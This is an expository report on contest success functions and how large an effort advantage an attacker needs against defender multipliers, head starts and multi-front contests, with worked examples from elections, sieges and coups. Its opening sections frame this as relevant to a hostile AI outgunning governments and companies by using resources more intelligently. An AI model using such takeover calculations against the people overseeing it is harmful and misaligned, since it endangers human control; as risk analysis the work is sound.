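# Contest models that favour the defender, and how large an advantage an attacker needs to overcome them

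## What is a contest success function, and how can one favour the defender?

In economics and game theory, a contest is a situation in which opponents spend resources to win something that only one of them can have, and the loser does not get its spending back. Lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races and wars are examples. A contest success function is the formula in a model of a contest that calculates each side's chance of winning from the efforts of both sides.

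The simplest contest success functions give both sides equal chances when their efforts are equal. But in many real contests one side starts with an advantage. An army behind walls, a party in office or a firm with loyal customers will probably beat a challenger that only matches its effort. How much more effort the challenger needs matters to military planners. It also matters to people who worry about advanced AI, because a hostile AI system would presumably start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it, and would have to make up the difference by using its own resources better.

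### The ratio form

*The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) builds a contest from five parts: the contenders, the actions open to them, a prize, a cost for each action, and a success function that links actions to chances of winning. A contender's expected gain is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spent. Suppose two neighbours go to court over a strip of land worth $100,000 to each. If one spends $20,000 on lawyers and so has a 60% chance of winning, her expected gain is $60,000 minus $20,000, or $40,000.

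Her 60% also depends on what the other neighbour spends. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest Functions*, identify this as a main difference between success functions and the production functions of ordinary economics. In a factory the inputs work together, while in a contest one side's input works against the other's.

The most common formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking*, an essay of 1980, is about rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a privilege (a monopoly, say) instead of producing anything. Jia and colleagues mention a game about advertising from 1958 that already used a ratio of this sort, but it was Tullock's version, with an adjustable exponent, that later writers took up. With x for the attacker's effort, y for the defender's and p for the attacker's chance of winning, it reads:

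p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The defender wins with the remaining chance, 1 − p. If the efforts are equal, p is one half whatever the exponent.

The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. The higher r is, the more reliably the stronger side wins. If an attacker makes twice the defender's effort, its chance of winning at r = 1 is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. At r = 2 both efforts are squared first, so the chance is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. At r = 3 it is 8/(8 + 1), or 89%. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who applied Tullock's formula to armed conflict, called the exponent the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) and the "decisiveness parameter" in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000).

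The parameter r can be thought of as a measure of how little luck matters. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues review proofs that, for suitable distributions of the random number, this model gives exactly the ratio form, with r depending on how much the random number varies. As r falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as r grows without limit, the side that makes more effort always wins, however small the difference in effort. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations, a 1916 model of military combat, correspond to this upper extreme, because the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, is certain to win.

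A low r helps whichever side is weaker, not defenders in particular. It hurts an attacker that relies on superior strength, because a weaker defender will sometimes win by luck, and the attacker needs much more strength to make that unlikely.

### Odds

Calculations with the ratio form are much easier in odds than in percentages. Odds are the chance of winning, p, divided by the chance of losing, 1 − p. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or "four to one". Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the chance of winning again.

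In the ratio form the attacker's chance is x^r over a certain sum and the defender's chance is y^r over the same sum. Divide one by the other and the sum cancels:

p / (1 − p) = (x / y)^r

This version makes it easier to see that only the ratio of the efforts matters, so the odds stay the same if both sides double their efforts or if effort is counted in cents instead of dollars. It also makes it easier to see that advantages multiply. At r = 2, each time the attacker alone doubles its effort, its odds quadruple, from 1 to 4 to 16. Its chances of winning are then 50%, 80% and 94%, so the gains seem to shrink even though the odds grow by the same factor each time.

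The main alternative to this formula is the difference form, p = 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x))), in which the chances depend on the gap between the efforts and follow an S-shaped logistic curve. The parameter k has roughly the same effect as r in the ratio form.

### The required advantage

The required advantage, R, is the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's at which the attacker reaches a stated chance of winning. When the formula has no bias in it, R follows from the odds equation by taking the r-th root of both sides:

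R = (p / (1 − p))^(1/r)

For a 90% chance, the odds are 9, so R is 9 when r = 1 and 3 (the square root of 9) when r = 2. The table gives more values, all for a contest where neither side has a built-in advantage.

| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning with twice the effort | R for a 50% chance | R for a 90% chance | R for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1 | 81 | 9,801 |
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
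| 2 | 80% | 1 | 3 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 89% | 1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The advantage an attacker needs varies enormously, even before the model favours the defender. It depends on both r and the chance of winning that the attacker wants, which in turn depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker that can try again next week may accept a 50% chance, or a good deal less. One that expects its opponents to destroy it after a failed attempt will want a chance nearer 99%, which may be unachievable at low r.

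R is a single number only because the ratio form ignores the overall scale of the fight. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) sets up simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software vulnerabilities. In both, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. If conflicts work this way, R changes as both sides grow, and a value from a small conflict may be wrong for a large one.

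### What counts as effort

So far "effort" could mean money, soldiers or hours of work. But a good general can get more fighting power from a million dollars than a bad one. Jia and colleagues account for this by treating effort as the output of a production process. In a war, the effort in the formula is military capacity on the battlefield, which each side produces from labour and weapons, possibly with different skill. Hirshleifer makes the same allowance more briefly when he says that each side's resources could carry an "effectiveness coefficient".

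In this report, a side's effective effort is the resources it commits multiplied by how well it uses them. R is a ratio of effective efforts, so a side can reach it by committing more resources, using its resources better, or both.

The working assumption is that intelligence multiplies the effect of resources, so an attacker that is ten times as good at using its resources counts as having ten times as much. If an attacker has a hundredth of the defender's resources and wants a 90% chance of winning, again with no bias in the formula, then at r = 2 it needs R = 3. It therefore has to use each unit of its resources 300 times as well as the defender does. At r = 1 it has to use each unit 900 times as well.

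The assumption implies that an attacker with no resources has no effective effort, however intelligent it is, because any multiple of zero is zero. Some readers will find this suspicious. In practice, a clever attacker would first try to acquire some resources, but that is arguably a contest of its own. A difference in test scores or chess ratings does not come with a conversion into "times as well", so the conversion has to come from evidence. Intelligence could also enter the formula in other ways, for instance by raising r, wearing down the defender's built-in advantage or finding a weak point that nobody is guarding.

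### Four places for a defender's advantage

A defender's advantage can come from the formula, from what each side gives up or stands to gain, from the rule for who wins the whole conflict, or from preparations made before the attack. An attacker has to do different things to overcome each of these.

When the formula favours one side, equal efforts no longer give equal chances of winning. A modeller can multiply the defender's term by a defender multiplier, d, or add a fixed head start, b, that doesn't depend on the defender's effort. With r = 1 and d = 3, an attacker that matches the defender's effort wins one time in four. Jia and colleagues give the example of a lawsuit in which the side arguing for the truth has the advantage when both sides spend the same amount. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of models in which opponents divide limited resources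 among several contests, compare this kind of favouritism to home-field advantage in sport.

Stakes and costs work differently. Here the formula can be perfectly even, and the defender still tends to win because it has more to lose, or because effort costs it less, and so it spends more. One of Corchón's examples has two political parties buying advertising before an election. Each party's chance is its share of all the advertising, which is the ratio form with r = 1, and each chooses the amount that leaves it best off after paying the bill. Call the challenger the attacker and the incumbent the defender. One more unit of advertising raises the challenger's chance by y/(x + y)² and the incumbent's by x/(x + y)². Each party goes on buying until that gain, times the value it puts on office, is down to the price of a unit. If the price is the same for both, and V_A and V_D are the values that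 challenger and incumbent put on office, then V_A × y = V_D × x, or:

x / y = V_A / V_D

The parties spend in proportion to what they stand to gain. If office is worth three times as much to the incumbent as to the challenger, the incumbent spends three times as much and the challenger wins 25% of the time.

That is the same 25% as in the example with d = 3, but the cause is different. In the election, R for an even chance is still 1, so the challenger could get an even chance by matching the incumbent's spending, but does not find it worth the money. With d = 3, the attacker has already matched the defender and still loses three times out of four. A more determined attacker, or one with very cheap resources, would easily overcome an advantage in stakes, but would still have to reach a higher R to overcome an advantage in the formula.

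Many conflicts consist of several separate contests, or fronts, and the rule for deciding the overall winner can favour one side. If the attacker must win on every front, each additional front is another opportunity to fail. An attacker with a 50% chance on each of three independent fronts wins all three only 12.5% of the time, even though no single front favours the defender. The rule can also favour the attacker. Paarporn and Marden analyse a computer network in which the attacker needs only one hole and the defender has to cover them all, so each additional front makes defence harder.

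Finally, a defender can prepare before the fight begins. Paarporn and Marden describe a two-stage model in which an operator first places some resources at particular sites, where the attacker can see them, and then competes with its remaining resources. Such preparation can help the defender win the fight or deter the attacker from starting one. A formula for the outcome of a fight does not show this deterrent effect on its own.

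These places overlap in practice. A modeller could treat a city wall as a multiplier on the garrison, as a head start, or as spending the city made years earlier, but including it twice will overstate how safe the city is. Historical evidence also mixes several effects together. The outcome of a siege reflects the walls, the garrison's fear of what would happen if the city fell, the number of gates the besiegers had to take and the city's stored grain, and estimating how much of the result each one explains requires further assumptions.

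## How much stronger must an attacker be on a single front?

In a small conflict, a multiplier, a head start, and a fixed lead for the defender in the difference form can look alike. Once both sides commit more resources, the advantage an attacker needs is very different under each type of bias, which matters for a challenger facing a large, well-funded incumbent.

### A multiplier on the defender's term

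Put the defender multiplier d into the ratio form and the attacker's chance becomes:

p = x^r / (x^r + d y^r)

The attacker's odds are (x/y)^r divided by d. Solving for the ratio of efforts gives the required advantage:

R = (d p / (1 − p))^(1/r)

This is the R of an unbiased contest times d^(1/r). The r-th root applies to the bias as well as to the odds, so the same multiplier costs an attacker far more effort when luck plays a large part. For d = 3:

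| Decisiveness r | R for a 50% chance | R for a 90% chance | R for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 729 | 88,209 |
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 297 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 5.2 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 3 | 6.7 |

In each row, the bias multiplies the other figures by the figure for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance at r = 1, an attacker needs 27 times the defender's effort, instead of 9 times without the bias. At r = 0.5, it needs 729 times instead of 81. But an attacker that only matches the defender's effort wins 25% of the time in every row.

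So d alone doesn't determine how strong the attacker must be. People often describe a defender's advantage as an exchange rate, for instance that one soldier behind a wall is worth three in the open. The 3 then belongs inside the power, as (3y)^r, so d equals 3^r and the attacker needs three times the defender's effort for even odds, whatever r is. A modeller who instead sets d = 3 at r = 2 will wrongly conclude that 1.73 times is enough.

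A multiplier can also arise without walls, for example when a judge initially doubts that a defendant is guilty. Jia and colleagues describe a model of a trial in which the judge starts with a belief about the defendant's guilt and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. In the simplest version, the judge's final odds of guilt are the starting odds times the ratio of the plaintiff's evidence to the defendant's. If the judge starts out thinking guilt is 25% likely, and the plaintiff's chance of winning equals the judge's final belief, then d is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

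### Why a power and a multiplier?

The formula would be rather arbitrary if its only merit were convenience. In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas derived the unbiased version from axioms, meaning general properties that a success function ought to have. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, restates the derivation for contests with three or more contestants. Roughly, the axioms are:

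- More effort raises a contestant's own chance, unless it is already certain to win.
- The relative chances of any two contestants do not depend on what the others do (this follows from Luce's choice axiom, which comes from the theory of individual choice).
- Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chance. Economists call this homogeneity of degree zero, or scale invariance.
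- Only efforts matter, not identities, so two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances. This is anonymity.

Under the first two axioms, each contestant has a score that depends only on its own effort, and its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Scale invariance means that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves every chance unchanged, so it must multiply every score by a common factor. The only continuous increasing functions with this property are powers, a·x^r, where x is effort and the exponent r is the same for all contestants. The weight a can differ between contestants unless anonymity is also assumed, which makes the weights equal.

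Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, extended the result to what they call an unfair contest by dropping the anonymity axiom. The two sides' weights can then differ, and d is the defender's weight divided by the attacker's. This multiplier is therefore the only bias compatible with the other axioms. A model with any other kind of bias must violate one of them, in practice usually scale invariance.

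Yu points out that the proofs need at least three contestants, and that the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy found counterexamples for two. The proofs rely heavily on the axiom about relative chances, which places no restriction on a two-sided contest because there are no other contestants to ignore. The ratio form is therefore a reasonable choice for one attacker and one defender, but the axioms do not require it.

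The advantage an attacker needs also depends on the choice of formula. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) derives a family of formulas in which a wide enough margin guarantees a win. In the scale-invariant version for two sides, the attacker's chance rises linearly with the logarithm of x/y until it reaches 100%. Suppose the constants are set so that even odds again take three times the defender's effort, and the chance changes as fast around that point as it does in the ratio form with r = 1. A 90% chance then takes about 15 times the defender's effort, compared with 27 times in the ratio form. A 99% chance takes about 21 times, compared with 297, and the attacker is certain to win at about 22 times.

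The two formulas would be hard to tell apart using data from fairly even fights. But they differ by a factor of 14 for near-certain victory, so a large R for a 99% chance mostly reflects the tail of the chosen formula, where there will usually be few cases to check it against.

### A head start

With a head start b, the attacker's chance is:

p = x^r / (x^r + b + y^r)

The odds are x^r / (b + y^r), and the required advantage is:

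R = ((p / (1 − p)) × (1 + b / y^r))^(1/r)

The formula for a head start has 1 + b/y^r where the formula for a multiplier has d. A head start therefore acts like a multiplier that shrinks toward 1 as the defender's own effort grows. With b = 10 and r = 1, an attacker needs 11 times the defender's effort for even odds if the defender's effort is 1, but only 1.1 times if it is 100.

In both cases the attacker needs ten extra units. An attacker may easily reach an R of 11 against a defender who commits almost nothing, but be unable to reach an R of 1.1 against one who commits a great deal.

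The head start fades more slowly as y grows when luck matters more. With the same b and r = 0.5, the attacker needs 121 times the defender's effort for even odds when y = 1, and still needs 4 times when y = 100. At r = 2, the attacker needs 3.3 times the defender's effort when y = 1, and the head start makes almost no difference by y = 100.

A head start breaks scale invariance. In Yu's example, three contestants each have a head start of 1 and make efforts of 2, 1 and 0. The strongest has a score of 3 out of a total of 6, so a 50% chance of winning. If all three double their efforts, its score is 5 out of 9, and its chance rises to 56%. The head start b is therefore meaningless without a unit. At r = 1, a head start of 10 with effort measured in dollars is the same as a head start of 1,000 with effort measured in cents.

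Applied economists have long used head starts, but Yu cites a complaint by another economist, Kirkegaard, that the practice lacked foundations and so looked ad hoc. Yu responds by weakening scale invariance instead of abandoning it. Yu defines a contestant's influence on a rival as the fall in the rival's chance of winning caused by the contestant's effort, as a proportion of the chance the rival would have had without that effort. Yu's axiom is that the ratio between two contestants' influences on each other stays the same when all efforts grow by the same factor. Together with the first two axioms in the list above, it gives every contestant a score of b + a·x^r. Scale invariance then applies only to a·x^r, the part of the score that comes from effort, and does not restrict the head start b.

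Yu also reads the formula as a two-step process. First, the efforts either produce a winner or settle nothing, and the chance that they settle nothing is b / (x^r + b + y^r). Second, an unsettled contest goes to whoever holds the head start. Jia and colleagues review formulas for contests that can end in a draw, and these contain the same constant, b. A defender therefore has a head start when a stalemate leaves it in place, as a failed siege or a stalled coup often does.

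On this reading, the head start fades because larger efforts make stalemates rarer, but it isn't obvious that they do. If large conflicts stall as often as small ones, b has to grow with the efforts, and the head start becomes a multiplier.

### A gap instead of a ratio

In the difference form, a fixed bonus b for the defender gives:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y + b − x)))

The attacker now has to close a gap:

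x − y = b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / k

With b = 10 and k = 0.1, the attacker must exceed the defender's effort by 10 units for even odds, 32 for a 90% chance of winning and 56 for a 99% chance. These leads are the same whether the defender's effort is 1 or 1,000. For a 90% chance, the attacker therefore needs 33 times the defender's effort when that effort is 1, and 3% more than the defender's effort when it is 1,000.

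Hirshleifer had two main reasons for wanting the difference form. First, in the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort. He thought this unrealistic, since a nation that surrenders usually keeps something, if only because the victor must spend resources to find and extract all the spoils. Second, he thought the largest gains in war should come when an army goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The difference form is steepest at equal effort, while the ratio form at r = 2 is steepest when a side has only 58% of its opponent's effort. As evidence, Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which are steepest near equal forces.

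He therefore expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to fit conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

The argument about refuges works better for shares of a prize than for chances of victory, since a beaten army may well keep a tenth of its territory. But the formula treats both sides alike, so with the numbers above, an attacker has a 27% chance of winning even if neither side makes any effort, which is hard to believe for a coup that nobody has started.

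The difference form is also more closely related to the ratio form than it looks. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages classify Hirshleifer's logistic curve as a member of the ratio family, because each side's chance is proportional to e raised to k times its effort. The defender's bonus divides the attacker's odds by e^(kb), or 2.7 in the example, so an attacker that matches the defender's effort has a 27% chance at any scale. The percentage lead needed to offset the bonus shrinks as both sides' efforts grow.

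### When both sides choose their effort

Now suppose that the efforts are no longer fixed, and each side chooses its best effort given the other's. Both sides value the prize at V, and a unit of effort costs the attacker c_A and the defender c_D. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of efforts at which neither side can do better by changing its own effort.

With a multiplier, one more unit of effort raises the attacker's chance by r p(1 − p)/x. One more unit from the defender lowers it by r p(1 − p)/y. As in the election example, the gain times V equals the cost of a unit at each side's best choice, so:

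V r p(1 − p) = c_A x = c_D y

Both sides end up with the same bill. The ratio of efforts x/y is therefore c_D/c_A, and putting that into the odds gives:

p / (1 − p) = (c_D / c_A)^r / d

In *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) work out the case of equal costs, where both sides exert equal effort and the attacker's odds are 1/d. For a prize of $1 million, with d = 3 and r = 1, each side spends $187,500 and the attacker wins 25% of the time. The attacker's expected gain is $62,500, and the defender's is $562,500. A larger prize raises spending in proportion but doesn't change the attacker's chance of winning.

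To do better, the attacker needs a lower cost of effort. Solving the last equation for c_D/c_A gives R again, so at r = 1 and d = 3 the attacker's cost must be one third of the defender's for an even chance of winning, and 1/27 of it for a 90% chance.

This equilibrium exists only if r is low enough. With equal costs and d of at least 1, Häfner and Nöldeke's condition is r ≤ 1 + 1/d, which is 1.33 for d = 3. With unequal costs, the same condition is that r times the favourite's chance of winning must not exceed 1. Above the limit, the weaker side would lose money on average, so it would rather spend nothing. But the stronger side would then cut its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side would want to compete again. No fixed pair of efforts is stable, so both sides have to randomise.

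The limit is quite restrictive, since an attacker that is 90% likely to win can be in this kind of equilibrium only if r is at most 1.11. At r = 2 and d = 3, R still gives the odds for any efforts the two sides make, but the equation for the odds no longer predicts which efforts they will choose. Levine and Mattozzi (2021) remark in *Success in contests* that few general results are known for such cases beyond the existence of equilibrium.

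A head start works differently. If r = 1, effort costs both sides 1 per unit, and the prize V is worth more than four times the head start b, the attacker chooses x = V/4 and the defender adds just enough effort to its head start to match. With V = 100 and b = 10, the attacker exerts 25 units of effort and the defender 15, and each wins half the time. The head start saves the defender 10 units of effort but doesn't raise its chance of winning. Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak, in *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, attribute this result to Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) and show that it depends on the constant cost of effort.

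If each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, the attacker makes more effort than the defender but is still less likely to win. With V = 100 and b = 10 as before, and one more unit costing a tenth of the effort already made, the attacker's effort is about 15.6 and the defender's 11.4. The attacker then wins 42% of the time. Rising costs are probably the more realistic assumption for an attacker that has to recruit or build in a hurry.

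With constant costs of 1 and a prize worth no more than the head start b, the attacker's best choice is to make no effort, and the defender needn't make any either. Hirshleifer called it a crucial flaw of the ratio form that neither peace nor one-sided submission can be an equilibrium. He is right when there is no head start, but adding one partly answers his objection, because it allows peace without switching to the difference form.

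In the difference form, it is common for one or both sides to spend nothing. In Hirshleifer's example of peace, k = 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side, and neither spends anything. If one side values the prize at 400 instead, it makes an effort of 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the other spends nothing. With constant costs and unequal prizes, there is no equilibrium in which both sides make a steady positive effort, because an extra unit of effort changes the chances by the same amount whichever side adds it. A fixed bonus doesn't change this.

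### Which advantages can an attacker outgrow?

The next table shows the R needed for a 90% chance as the defender's effort grows. The two ratio-form columns use r = 1, and the difference form uses k = 0.1.

| Defender's effort | Multiplier, d = 3 | Head start, b = 10 | Difference form, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 99 | 33 |
| 10 | 27 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 27 | 9.9 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 9.1 | 1.03 |

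A head start matters less as both sides commit more. R falls towards 9, the figure for an unbiased contest, but no lower, because luck matters as much as before. A multiplier's effect does not shrink as both sides commit more, and a larger prize does not reduce it when both sides choose their efforts.

In the difference form, the bonus and the luck both become negligible next to the efforts as the conflict grows, provided k stays fixed. A fixed k assumes that a war between armies of a million involves no more luck, in absolute terms, than a skirmish between patrols. If luck grows in proportion to the efforts, k shrinks in inverse proportion to them, and the part of the lead needed to cover luck grows with the conflict. Only the bonus then becomes negligible, much as with a head start.

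Real defenders presumably have both kinds of advantage. Yu's general formula allows for this by giving the defender a term of b + d·y^r, in which b becomes negligible when y is large. So d and r matter most to a challenger facing a rich and active incumbent, and b matters mainly where the defender is doing little. An attacker may also be able to lower the multiplier instead of increasing its own effort. If it could bring d down from 3 to 1, by turning the judge or finding a way round the wall, it would avoid having to increase its effort threefold at r = 1 or ninefold at r = 0.5.

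## How much stronger must an attacker be if it has to win on every front?

An attacker that wants to black out a city has to cut every power line that feeds it. A group that wants to seize a state may have to take the presidential palace, the army's headquarters and the main broadcaster on the same night. In all-fronts attacks like these, the defender keeps the prize if it holds a single front. Engineers call this arrangement a parallel system, because it works as long as any one component does, and they create one when they add backups.

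### Fixed efforts, spread evenly

Suppose there are n fronts and each side divides its effort equally among them. Suppose also that the attacker gets one attempt and that outcomes on different fronts are independent (dropping either of these assumptions generally helps the attacker). If the attacker has probability p of winning each front, it wins them all with probability p^n. To win overall with probability P, it therefore needs a probability of P^(1/n) on each front. With ten fronts, a 50% chance of winning overall requires about a 93% chance on each.

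Let O be the odds of winning one front at that chance:

O = P^(1/n) / (1 − P^(1/n))

The formula for R with a defender multiplier d still applies, with O in place of the single-front odds:

R = (d O)^(1/r)

Both sides divide their effort among the fronts in the same way, so the ratio of their efforts on each front equals the ratio of their total efforts. The table shows R when no front favours the defender.

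| Fronts | Chance needed on each front for 50% overall | R for 50%, r = 1 | R for 50%, r = 2 | R for 90%, r = 1 | R for 90%, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 71% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 18 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 87% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 47 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 93% | 13.9 | 3.7 | 94 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 97% | 28.4 | 5.3 | 189 | 13.8 |

At r = 1, R equals O, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of fronts. To have a 90% chance of winning on every front, an attacker can have only a 10% chance of failing on at least one. With ten fronts, that allows about a 1% chance of failure on each, or odds of about 99 to 1. With twenty fronts, it allows only about 0.5% on each, so the odds have to roughly double. A good approximation is O = n / ln(1/P) − 0.5, which gives 1.44n − 0.5 for an even chance of winning overall and 9.5n − 0.5 for a 90% chance.

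At r = 2, R is the square root of O, so it takes about four times as many fronts to double it.

Having to win on all n fronts has much the same effect as a multiplier of n on one front. For a 90% chance at r = 1, an attacker needs 94 times the defender's effort on ten unbiased fronts, and 90 times on a single front with d = 10. If the fronts differ, their multipliers roughly add up. Adding nine easy fronts with d = 0.1 each to the one with d = 10 raises R only from 90 to 99. The number of fronts is therefore not very informative without some idea of how hard each one is.

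If every front favours the defender, the effect of that advantage multiplies with the effect of having to win on every front. With d = 3 on each of ten fronts, an attacker needs R = 283 at r = 1, or R = 16.8 at r = 2, for a 90% chance of winning on all ten.

Head starts also add up across fronts. If the defender has a head start of b on each front and a total effort of Y, then at r = 1, R = O × (1 + nb/Y). With b = 10 and Y = 100, the R needed for an even chance is 1.1 on a single front but 28 on ten. The head starts have little effect only when Y is much larger than nb.

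### Spreading or massing

The figures for r = 2 are for a defender that spreads its effort evenly. Spreading it evenly is a mistake if the attacker can't see where the defenders are.

Take ten fronts and an attacker with 3.7 times the defender's effort, which the table gives as enough for an even chance. Now let the defender pick one front at random and put everything there. The attacker wins the other nine unopposed. On the guarded front, though, it has only 37% of the defender's effort, and at r = 2 that gives it a 12% chance. To get back to an even chance, it has to match the defender's whole effort on all ten fronts, so R is 10. For a 90% chance R is 30, about three times the figure in the table. At r = 2, for any overall chance of at least 50%, the formula becomes:

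R = n × (d P / (1 − P))^(1/2)

This is proportional to n, just as at r = 1. Neither side can improve on it by dividing its effort differently.

At r = 2 the defender does better to mass its effort on one front, because the formula squares effort and a tenth of the effort counts for only a hundredth as much. At r = 1 it counts for a tenth, so the defender does better to spread. An attacker with 13.9 times the defender's effort then has a 50% chance of winning against a defender spread over ten fronts, but a 58% chance against one massed on a single front. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, solves the case of fixed budgets at r = 1 and finds that the two sides' spending on each front is in the same ratio as their budgets, so the r = 1 columns are correct.

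Massing works only if the defender keeps secret which front it is guarding. If the attacker found out, it could send nearly everything there and would need only R = 1 for an even chance. A defender that knows the attacker is watching should spread its effort instead, which brings the required R back to 3.7. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, have in mind information networks, transport networks and borders, where a defender can often hide its forces or move them too quickly for an attacker to react. It is unclear how far this holds against an attacker with very good reconnaissance.

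### When both sides choose their effort

So far, each side's effort has been fixed. If each side instead chooses how much effort to make, an attacker facing many fronts may decide that the attack isn't worth it.

Economists have mostly studied the opposite problem, in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. Clark and Konrad (2007) solved a game of this kind in *Asymmetric Conflict*. Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in a comment titled *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, note that the game in which the attacker has to win every front is the same game with the two sides relabelled. The results below are therefore Clark and Konrad's, with attacker and defender swapped. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, proved that the equilibrium is unique and tested Clark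 and Konrad's game on students in a laboratory.

Let r = 1, with no bias on any front and a cost of 1 for each unit of effort. The prize is worth V_A to the attacker and V_D to the defender. Winning a particular front matters to the attacker only if it wins all the others too. Holding that front matters to the defender only if it loses all the others, since otherwise it has already kept the prize. Both sides therefore discount a front by the same probability, and the discount cancels when one compares their efforts. As in the election with two parties, each side spends in proportion to what it stands to gain, so the attacker's chance on each front is V_A / (V_A + V_D), and its overall chance is:

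P = (V_A / (V_A + V_D))^n

The attacker has to pay for effort on all n fronts, however. With p as its chance on one front, its best effort there costs V_A × P × (1 − p), and its expected gain after paying for all of them is:

V_A × P × (1 − n(1 − p))

The attacker's expected payoff is negative if its chance of winning each front, p, is below 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of fronts. With ten fronts, the attacker needs at least a 90% chance of winning each one to avoid an expected loss. Equivalently, V_A must be at least (n − 1) V_D, where V_A and V_D are the values of the prize to the attacker and the defender. An attacker above this threshold always attacks. With four fronts and a prize worth five times as much to the attacker as to the defender, the attacker wins all four fronts 48% of the time.

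Below the threshold, no fixed pair of efforts is stable, for the same reason as on a single front when r is too high. In equilibrium, the defender always makes the same modest effort on each front. The attacker attacks with probability V_A / ((n − 1) V_D) and otherwise does nothing. When it attacks, it makes n − 1 times the defender's effort on every front, so it wins all of them with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, and its expected gain is zero.

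Suppose there are four fronts and each side values the prize at $1 million. The threshold is three times the defender's valuation, or $3 million, so the attacker's valuation is well below it.

- The attacker attacks a third of the time. When it does, it spends about $79,000 on each front, or $316,000 in all.
- The defender spends about $26,000 on each front, or $105,000 in all.
- An attack succeeds on all four fronts 31.6% of the time, which is just enough to pay for itself.
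- Overall, the attacker takes the prize about 10.5% of the time.

On a single front with the same prizes, each side would spend $250,000 and win half the time. Having four fronts instead cuts the defender's spending by more than half and its chance of losing by almost four fifths, and raises its expected gain from $250,000 to $789,000.

The probability of an attack can be read as the defender's uncertainty about an opponent whose plans it can't observe, so the attacker doesn't have to literally choose at random. Attacks are rare because the defender keeps spending on every front. If the attacker found the fronts undefended, it would no longer hold back.

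Kovenock and colleagues point out that a side with lower effort costs behaves like a side with a larger prize. With equal prizes and ten fronts, an attacker is at the threshold when its effort costs a ninth as much as the defender's. It has an even chance of winning when its effort costs 1/13.9 as much, and a 90% chance when it costs 1/94 as much. As on a single front, the last two defender-to-attacker cost ratios, 13.9 and 94, match the values of R for fixed efforts.

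An attacker that must win on every front needs a larger advantage as the number of fronts grows. Clark and Konrad found that even if every front favours the attacker, its payoff is zero once there are enough fronts. With a multiplier on each front, the threshold becomes V_A ≥ (n − 1) d V_D. An attacker whose effort counts triple on every front (d = 1/3) and whose prize equals the defender's can expect a profit with three fronts, but its expected gain is zero with four or more.

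The model also leaves out any punishment for failure beyond the wasted effort. Adding one makes attacks rarer but doesn't necessarily make the defender safer. Suppose that in the example with four fronts, a failed attacker loses another $1 million, perhaps because the defender confiscates everything it owns. The attacker then attacks only 17% of the time instead of 33%. But it attacks with a much larger advantage, because only a likely win is now worth the risk, and 72% of its attacks succeed. Its overall chance of taking the prize rises slightly, from 10.5% to 12%, partly because the defender relies on the punishment and spends less.

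### When the larger force always wins

At the other extreme, r is so high that the larger force always wins. Economists call this the auction form because the highest bidder takes the front, although the loser also forfeits its bid. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) suggests it for conflicts in which random noise has little effect.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in an earlier version of *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved this case directly, including the version in which the attacker has to win everything. The threshold is now V_A = n V_D instead of (n − 1) V_D. Below it, the equilibrium they construct works as follows:

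1. The defender picks one front at random and leaves the others empty. On the chosen front it puts a random amount between zero and V_A / n.
2. The attacker stays at home with probability 1 − V_A / (n V_D). Otherwise it draws a random amount from the same range and puts that amount on every front.
3. The attacker wins the empty fronts. On the guarded front, both sides have drawn from the same range, so the attacker wins half the time.

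The attacker's overall chance of winning is therefore V_A / (2n V_D), and its expected gain is again zero. Other equilibria exist, but in all of them the defender guards at most one front and the chance of an attack is the same.

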